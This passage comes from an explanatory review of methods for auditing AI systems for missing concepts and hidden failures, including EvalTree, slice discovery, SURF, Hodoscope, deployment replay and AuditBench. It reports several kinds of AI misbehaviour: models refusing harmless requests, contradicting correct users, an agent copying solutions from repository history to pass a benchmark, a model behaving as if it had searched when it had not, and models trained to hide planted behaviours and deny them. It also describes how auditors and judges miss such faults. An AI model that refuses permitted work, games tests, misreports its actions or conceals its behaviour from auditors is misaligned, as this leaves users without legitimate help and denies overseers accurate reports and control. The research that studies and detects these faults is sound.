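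However, a low score for the rejection feature means only that Llama did badly on the questions where the feature activated, whether or not those questions tested its ability to reject requests. The questions may also have been hard, and Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty.

Competency Gaps also compares its results with those of AutoDetect, a framework in which language models write and grade test questions in 116 categories. For Llama, Competency Gaps flagged 42 of the 43 categories that AutoDetect had found weak, but it also flagged all 73 of the others. For Gemma 2 2B, it flagged all 116. Because it flagged nearly every category, it would have recovered almost any list of known weaknesses.

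Bohacek and colleagues also found more than 8,000 gaps in Llama outside AutoDetect's categories. The threshold for a gap was 0.0067, so Llama must have failed almost completely wherever these concepts activated. That is hard to believe of so many well-tested concepts, given that Llama solves 43% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH. Many of the concepts probably activated on only a handful of questions. When listing the best and worst concepts of three other models, Bohacek and colleagues included only those that activated in at least five benchmarks and had at least 50 supporting questions. An auditor should set a similar minimum from the start.

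Random variation in the choice of questions seems to be a smaller problem. Over 100 repetitions that each dropped a random fifth of the questions, the scores had standard deviations of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage.

An experiment can test a suspected weakness. Qwen3-4B had a low score for a feature described as foreign languages and names, so Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without names and three times with them. This is the right kind of test, but it is too small to be conclusive. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The experiment also had no version with English names, so it can't show whether foreign names or names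 in general caused the errors.

### Capability trees

An auditor who can't see a model's activations can still look for patterns in its test results. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, organise the questions of a benchmark into a tree of abilities:

1. A language model describes the ability that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding.
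3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups with similar embeddings, then splits each group again, down to single questions.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the abilities below it.

The method then goes down the tree and uses a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group as a weakness only if all its large enough subgroups also fall below the threshold. If a model does badly at abstract algebra but well at basic arithmetic, the method should report "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra". On MATH, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of questions that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

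Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods on simulated test results in which a model did worse on ten abilities they had chosen. EvalTree usually identified these abilities more accurately. The researchers also used its list of real weaknesses to generate training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with data generated from a general description of mathematical ability.

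A tree can also reveal a faulty test. In Chatbot Arena, some much weaker models ranked above GPT-4 in a group of questions about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of these questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied with them. GPT-4's low ranking reflected this preference rather than a lack of ability.

Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on five models and found that it described weaknesses more broadly than their own method did. For example, EvalTree listed techniques for finding the roots of polynomials, while their method listed multi-digit numbers. The broader descriptions are probably easier to act on, but the number of weaknesses is a poor measure of a model's quality. EvalTree reported 71 for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 42.7% of MATH right, and 4 for Gemma 2 2B, which got 5.3% right. This is presumably because a model that fails almost everywhere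 has few areas that stand out as weaker than the rest.

The tree contains only abilities that the benchmark's questions require. It can help the hospital discover that its network misfiles messages about side effects, but not that the test has no such messages.

### Comparing a dataset with a sample of real cases

Average coverage over a dictionary is an arbitrary standard, since nobody expects a test of hospital messages to cover football. A sample of real cases is a better one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, apply this idea to training data. They collect a large set of relevant text, called the anchor set, and define coverage as

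number of relevant features active in the dataset / number of relevant features active in the anchor set

A feature is missing if it activates somewhere in the anchor set but nowhere in the dataset. The method uses each feature's strongest activation on any token instead of its average, so a brief mention in a long message still counts.

Li and colleagues looked for features missing from the training data of a model that detects toxic requests. They found 214, including one for cheating in exams, and had a language model write examples of them. Adding 200 of these examples raised the detector's score from 39.0% to 62.6%. The best of seven other ways of generating the same number of examples reached 58.8%. Across methods, feature coverage and the detector's score had a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that missing features can affect what a model learns, but it does not show that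 filling the same gaps in a test would reveal more failures.

The hospital could use last year's unlabelled messages as an anchor set and look for features that activate in them but not in its test. For example, it could compare the two hundred Spanish messages its interpreters wrote with the Spanish messages patients sent. The comparison needs no labels, but it can't find anything that last year's messages also lack.

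### Blind spots in image generators

The same kind of comparison works on a model's outputs. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that image generators draw too rarely or too often. They gave four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) the captions of 10,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection the generators had been trained on. They then ran the original and generated pictures through DINOv2, a separate vision model, and used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts to measure what the pictures contained.

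For each concept k, they calculated

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means the averages are equal. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, which all four generators failed to reproduce. Exaggerated ones included wood textures, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. All four generators left concepts out more than they exaggerated them. Some blind spots were specific to one generator. For example, only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan. The scores of the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46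 with Kandinsky's. An audit of one model may therefore reveal little about another, even when both were trained on the same collection. All four generators are now old, so current ones may not have the same blind spots.

Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show larger differences, but the cut-off for suppression, a δ below 0.1, is badly suited to them. It requires the average activation to be about 2.2 lower in the generated pictures than in the real ones. Activations can't be negative, so a concept that averages less than 2.2 in the real pictures can't count as suppressed, even if the generator never draws it. Ranking concepts by the proportion of activation lost would avoid this problem.

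A close match can be a bad sign. Some generated pictures had almost the same concepts as the originals because the generator had apparently memorised a template. Some large differences arise only because the caption doesn't mention everything in the picture.

If the hospital later used a language model to draft replies to patients, it could compare the drafts with nurses' replies to the same messages. Any concept that was common in the nurses' replies but rare in the drafts, such as "go to the emergency department now", would deserve attention, because the earlier audit of medical advice found that kind of failure.

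### Concepts outside the dictionary

Competency Gaps cannot detect a concept that the model lacks, because it takes its dictionary from the model under examination. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the method's most serious one for an audit of missing concepts. If the hospital's network has no feature for deaths, the method will not list deaths among the concepts missing from the test.

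It helps to take the dictionary from a model other than the one being audited. In the image study, DINOv2 could represent bird feeders whether or not a generator could draw them. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues point out that the method still misses concepts that DINOv2 or its dictionary captures poorly, and that 10,000 pictures may not include many rare concepts. To check whether its results were stable, the Competency Gaps study also analysed Llama with Gemma's dictionary and found similar themes. An auditor could also use a second dictionary to look for concepts that the first one lacks.

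Comparing tests with a written list of concepts can reveal omissions without a dictionary, and without any model needing to have a feature for the missing concepts. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. The six benchmarks were mostly general ones, so they give little evidence about the specialised safety tests that developers also run.

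### Using a language model to judge relevance

Researchers usually use a language model to decide which of the thousands of missing concepts matter. Bohacek and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether activating each concept would plausibly help or hurt accuracy on each benchmark. It classified 4.9% of Llama's concepts as relevant to WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word refers to, and 34.5% as relevant to Vectara, a test of factual accuracy. The proportion also depended on which model's concept dictionary was used. For Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, it was 30.7% with Llama's and 53.1% with Gemma's.

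The judge reads only a short description of each feature, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. Its instructions can also influence the findings. One prompt for finding critical concepts missing from a set of benchmarks included "metacognition", such as the ability to reject requests, among its examples. Bohacek and colleagues reported metacognition as one of the main themes among the missing concepts. The prompt did not affect the coverage scores, but it may have made this theme more prominent.

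Li and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of the features that their judge, GPT-4o mini, had selected as relevant. The annotators agreed that 84% to 86% of them were. Nobody checked the features it had rejected. In an audit, wrongly rejecting a concept is more dangerous than wrongly selecting one, because a rejected concept disappears from the results, while a person can quickly dismiss an irrelevant one.

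To test the effect of mistakes by the judge, they reversed 20% of its decisions at random. The toxicity detector's score fell only from 62.6% to 59.7%. But of all the features on either the original or the new list of missing features, only 67% were on both. Someone generating training data can probably tolerate this, but it matters more to an auditor, because the list is what the audit is meant to produce.

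Prandi and colleagues had a better design for checking a judge. They had experts label a random sample of 597 questions from all six benchmarks, which could reveal wrong rejections as well as wrong matches. The hospital could ask a triage nurse to review a random sample of the concepts its judge had rejected. A language model might reject "written by a relative on the patient's behalf" as irrelevant to sorting messages, but a nurse would know that some of those messages report a death.

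## Searching for failures without naming them in advance

An examiner who doesn't know which concept is missing can look for patterns in the system's behaviour. Depending on the method, the examiner still has to supply the correct answers to a large set of inputs, a written description of a type of failure, two groups to compare, or only a record of how people use the system.

### Groups of inputs with unusually many errors

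Slice discovery needs labelled inputs but no list of groups. It looks for error slices, coherent groups of inputs on which a model does markedly worse than its average. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require that

E[ℓ | S = 1] > E[ℓ] + ε

Here ℓ is the model's loss on an input (in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), S = 1 means the input belongs to the slice, and ε is a margin the examiner chooses.

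Suppose the hospital tests its network on 10,000 labelled messages and the network misfiles 400, an error rate of 4%. Relatives wrote 150 of the messages on a patient's behalf, and the network misfiles 45 of those, or 30%. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the relatives' messages qualify because 30% is more than 14%. The problem is hard to see in the overall error rate, since even a perfect fix for the relatives' messages would lower it only from 4% to 3.55%. About one in nine of the 400 errors is a relative's message, so someone who read them all might not notice the connection.

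The condition is too easy to satisfy by itself, since the 400 misfiled messages form a group with an error rate of 100%. The group also has to be coherent. Yu and colleagues turn each input into an embedding, link it to its nearest neighbours, and give it a weight w between 0 and 1. They choose the weights that maximise

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>q<sub>ij</sub>, with Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> ≤ αn

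where q<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours inputs the model gets wrong, and the second favours inputs that lie close together. The examiner sets the balance between them, λ, and the size of the slice as a share of all n inputs, α.

On a benchmark where the true slices were known, 61% of the top ten inputs in the group the method found for rare slices belonged to the true slice, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method. In real use, the examiner doesn't know how large the slice is. If the hospital set α to 5%, the method would return 500 messages, and relatives could have written at most 150 of them.

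Slice discovery returns a group of messages without a name, so a person has to read them, work out what they have in common and decide whether the pattern matters. That person should also check the pattern on fresh messages, because a search through many possible groups will find some with high error rates by chance. The method also treats the staff's labels as correct, so it would miss notices of death that the staff had labelled as appointments.

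### Slices that come with an explanation

Some newer methods try to explain what the members of a slice have in common. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is for software that locates objects in pictures, starts with possible explanations and then looks for the slices. A language model draws on general knowledge and descriptions of the pictures to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model scores how well each object or region fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

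On a benchmark of expert-defined slices, 73% of the method's top ten results were correct, compared with 63% for the best alternative. The experts had defined those slices after studying the errors, and the researchers then replaced every error outside them with the correct answer. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method recovers patterns that people had already noticed, not whether it can find new ones.

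Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, take the explanation from the model itself. They use concept bottleneck models, whose answers depend only on their estimates of the listed concepts. For each mistake, they set one concept at a time to "absent" and to "present" and calculate how much the prediction changes:

T<sub>i</sub> = (1 − ĉ<sub>i</sub>) D(ŷ<sub>i=0</sub> ‖ ŷ) + ĉ<sub>i</sub> D(ŷ<sub>i=1</sub> ‖ ŷ)

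Here ĉ<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability that concept i is present, ŷ is the original prediction, ŷ<sub>i=0</sub> and ŷ<sub>i=1</sub> are the predictions after each change, and D measures the difference between two predictions. The method keeps the most influential concepts, groups the mistakes by the model's estimates of those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most affect which mistakes belong to it. In a model that diagnoses skin cancer, a group of missed melanomas might get the keyword "dark skin".

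Such an explanation is more likely to reflect the cause of the error than a caption from a separate model, but it can use only the concepts on the list. Konforti and colleagues reason that mistakes in these models often begin with a wrong estimate of a listed concept. A missing concept can make the answer wrong even when all of these estimates are right, so an auditor looking for omissions should read those cases first.

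A person reviews the slices here too, using a ranking. Slices rank higher if their members share the same wrong answer and lie close together, and lower if they are very small. The ranking saves time, but a rare category gap may well produce a very small slice and so rank low.

A person can also take part in the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could then suggest a similar mistake, such as GPT-5's wrong answer about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. An annotator decides whether the two mistakes belong together, and the algorithm uses each decision to choose the next case.

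The researchers tried this on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. For one slice, a classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than those defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. People had defined all these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that an annotator can extend a known group with few labels, but someone still has to notice the group's first members.

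### Starting from a description of a failure

SURF, a tool that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, introduced, needs no labelled inputs because it generates its own. The examiner describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and SURF searches for prompts that trigger it:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian".
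2. The model under examination answers them.
3. A language model acting as judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the description. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. The next round favours attributes with larger weights.

The search typically runs for up to 20 rounds, with about 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on different attributes.

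The examiner has to describe the failure but doesn't need to know what causes it. If the hospital described the failure as "offers an appointment to someone who does not want one", the search might find notices of death even if no one had thought of them. It would be much more likely to find them if the list of attributes included something about bereavement. Murray and colleagues took their attributes from the public training data of an open model, Tülu 3, so a kind of message missing from that data would be hard to find.

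The researchers applied SURF to frontier models from late 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Each search produced 75 final prompts and answers, and the table shows the percentage that were failures.

| Model | Unnecessary code | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
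| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

These figures show how easily the search found each type of failure. They are not failure rates in ordinary use, because SURF selected the prompts for causing failures. A low figure is ambiguous. For example, searches for unnecessary mathematics mostly found little, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that either the models handle this well or the search was less effective at finding it.

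Some of the failures look like misplaced boundaries, since the models had suitable responses available but chose between them by superficial cues. When asked whether 5+8=13, Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as a riddle. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The failures also recurred when the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. Most searches still had average failure rates in the tens of percent.

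With SURF, the examiner writes a description of what counts as a problem, and the judge applies it. SURF will not find failures that fit none of the examiner's descriptions.

### Comparing groups of agents

A judge can also fail to recognise a problem that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which an AI agent working on a programming test had looked through the project's stored history, which contained the solution. The judge rated this as routine investigation. It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the exploit.

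Their tool, Hodoscope, leaves the judgment to a person and uses differences between groups to decide what that person should read first. The groups can be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. Hodoscope splits the record of each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out names specific to the project. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each group g and point p

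Δ<sub>g</sub>(p) = f<sub>g</sub>(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ<sub>g′≠g</sub> f<sub>g′</sub>(p)

where f<sub>g</sub>(p) is the density of the group's actions at that point and K is the number of groups. A positive value means that this group does such things more than the others do on average. The map shows these areas in red, and the reviewer clicks on points to read the actions.

Zhong and colleagues used it to compare models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software library. The benchmark's designers had left the library's history in place, so an agent could look up the original code. On the map, a cluster of actions that read the history stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, and the reviewers found that the model had been copying the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models, including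 GPT-5.2-Codex, each lost 12 to 13 percentage points.

For each discovery in the study, the researchers spent less than ten minutes and read no more than 12 actions. In another test, they ranked actions with Hodoscope and counted how many a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case. The average was four or fewer in all three datasets. In random order, it was 6 for Commit0, and 29 and 91 for the others. Hodoscope helped more when the misbehaviour was rare. Even without it, a person who read a few dozen of MiniMax's actions at random would probably have found the Commit0 exploit.

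The reviewer can give an automatic judge examples of what they find, but this can make the judge miss more failures. In one experiment, six examples of cheating helped two older judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. With the same examples, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini detected fell from 86% to 58% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, possibly because the model concentrated on the kinds of cheating in the examples.

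### Side effects of a change to a model

The same idea can reveal the side effects of modifying a model. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group a large set of prompts by topic and have the original and modified models answer each one. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

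Another language model then tests the hypothesis. It receives new answers without labels showing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description of one model or the other. If the scores separate the two models better than chance would explain, the hypothesis passes. The researchers correct for the number of hypotheses they test, so that on average no more than about 5% of those that pass should be false discoveries.

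To check whether the method could find a known change, researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a particular personality. They tried 36 personalities four times each, using prompts about other traits. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that described the right personality, and on average 65% of the prompt groups did.

They also examined three real modifications:

- Training Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning of a DeepSeek model made it stay on topic better, as one might expect. It also became more likely to reject harm and support human supervision. Of 135 hypotheses from a set of prompts about personality, 108 passed.
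- Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B made it drift into unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard personality test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.
- Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter had no detectable effect on the personality prompts. On prompts about people and other named subjects, the modified model more often gave incomplete or incorrect answers, though the difference was small.

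The findings depend heavily on the prompts. In the Harry Potter case, an examiner who had used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects. A hypothesis can also pass when some of its details are wrong, because it often combines several differences and only some of them may help tell the models apart. The statistical test establishes that the models differ, but a person has to decide whether the difference is a problem.

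### Failures that every group shares

Comparing groups cannot reveal a failure that is equally common in all of them. Suppose that reading the project's history makes up 12% of one model's actions and 2% of the actions of each of two others. These actions stand out on the map because of the difference of 10 percentage points. If the figure is 12% for all three models, there is no difference and the actions don't stand out, even though there is more cheating overall. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also applies to crosscoders, which compare models' activations, and to the method of Pope and colleagues, because a judge can't use a shared fault to tell two models apart.

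The hospital's old network and its replacement learned from the same staff labels, so it is quite likely that both send notices of death to appointments. If so, comparing the two would find no difference in how they handle these notices.

Choosing different groups to compare can help. If every model cheats on one benchmark, an examiner can compare the models' behavior there with their behavior on a benchmark where they can't cheat. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5, comparing its actions on ordinary programming tasks with those on impossible tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The hospital could compare its network with nurses who handle the same messages, as long as the nurses aren't limited to the four labels. But examiners who don't know what the failure is can't be sure which comparison would expose it.

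### Patterns in real conversations

Searching a record of real use doesn't require a second group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name that summarises each conversation with the company's chatbot, turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. A language model gives each group a title and description, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

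Analysts decide which groups of conversations deserve attention. In one case, Anthropic uncovered a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. The groups describe what people use the chatbot for, so a group with an ordinary title may still contain conversations that the chatbot handled badly.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. If one hospital message in two thousand reports a death, a sample of 100,000 contains about 50 such messages. With that minimum, Clio would keep them as a group only if it put all of them together, and some would probably be grouped with the cancellations instead.

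OpenAI has searched for failures more directly, using people's reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assess whether something the chatbot did wrong might explain it. Other steps group and summarise the problems found. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the chatbot supplied one that deleted entire rows. The fault became clear only when the user complained about the lost data.

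Here a language model first decides whether something is a problem. Sheahan compared such judges with human experts and found that GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at detecting problems and rating their severity. The method could work well for messages reporting a death, because a bereaved daughter who receives a new appointment for her father is likely to reply angrily. It would work less well for a patient with chest pain who waits two days for an answer and never writes again.

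### Replaying past traffic on a new model

Observation normally comes too late for an examination before deployment, but a developer can reuse old conversations to test a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI does this:

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, with everything that came before them, and remove the old model's replies and anything later.
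2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on their list.
4. They add any important new kinds to the list, and language models estimate how common each kind is.
5. After release, they repeat the measurements on real conversations to check the forecasts.

Nobody has to write test prompts. The researchers decide which new kinds of failure to add to the list, and language models classify whether a reply is an example of one.

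The researchers know of only one new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found this in replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran it.

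OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared forecasts with what happened after three releases. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Forecasts of frequency were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model, though they did better on the types that changed most.

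The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real service rather than from changes in what users wrote. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

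A realistic replay is harder when the model uses tools, because an untested model should not be able to change live files or send real messages. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Giving that model access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier responses made the imitation so realistic that GPT-5.4 could barely distinguish replayed work from real work.

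Realistic tests also make it less likely that a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each set of traditional tests.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. In a related post, OpenAI warns that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, so some failures may not appear.

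Audits can miss rare failures even when they use private data. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that a new type occurring in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times. This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears that often, and it does not estimate how many types remain undiscovered. If the auditing model classifies a behaviour as routine, as the judge did with the project's history, a larger sample will not help. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

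Old conversations also reflect what people expected of the old system. If the hospital's new network could answer medical questions as well as sort messages, patients might start to describe symptoms they used to report by telephone, and last year's messages would contain few such descriptions.

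## Experiments that test whether audits find what was planted or removed

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because either the system has no fault or the method missed one. To tell which, researchers need systems whose faults they already know. OpenAI could test its replay method on calculator hacking only because that behaviour was already known. Such cases are scarce, so researchers make their own. They train an odd behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors identify it.

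*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises of this kind with human teams. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden motive. In the other, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests. Human auditors are hard to find, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

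### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

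The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained the models again to deny it. A milder version of this training used only examples of good denials, and a harsher one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two versions of the secrecy training.

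The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and change its instructions, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model and tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer given such a list would still have to work out which guess was right.

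| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

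In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. The helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs for the chosen technique, runs them all and returns the results to the auditor.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 with chat alone, but in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. On average, the five tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the harsher training. The tools did not include natural language autoencoders, which had helped an agent find a hidden motive in Anthropic's own test.

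Success depended at least as much on how the researchers had built the target. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the harsher kind. The best tool, text completion with a helper, succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's habits will probably produce similar documents when given raw text to continue. The tool's overall success rate of 58% therefore partly measures how well it recovers training documents, and the training data is unlikely to contain documents describing a real fault.

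### Why useful evidence may not help the auditor

Some tools revealed good evidence when the researchers examined their output separately, yet did not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons.

The auditor often left a tool unused or used it badly. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway. The helper model improved results largely by handling these tools for the auditor.

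Tools can also distract an auditor. Auditors that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up problems the reports had suggested. They found more cases of deferring to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but fewer of excessive concern for animals (37, compared with 60). Steering towards honesty made some models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued these false leads.

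The third reason matters most for missing concepts. Recognising that evidence fits a known fault is much easier than thinking of the fault. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

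### When the known answer is wrong

A planted behaviour is useful for scoring only if the model has it and the researchers know what else they planted by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to search 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviours. It found one that they could reproduce, in which some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. This appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the harsher secrecy training. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. An auditor that had reported this fault in the original models would have been right but would have received no credit in the scoring.

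Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked whether some of the planted behaviours were present. They screened 13 models from a smaller set that Sheshadri and colleagues had built on Qwen3-14B, all trained on transcripts and given the harsher secrecy training. Before looking at the results, they registered two criteria. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

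Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to them when they were wrong, promote PRISM-4, favour Russian interests, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, and hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, or shows it no more than an ordinary model does, an auditor who fails to report it has not necessarily made a mistake.

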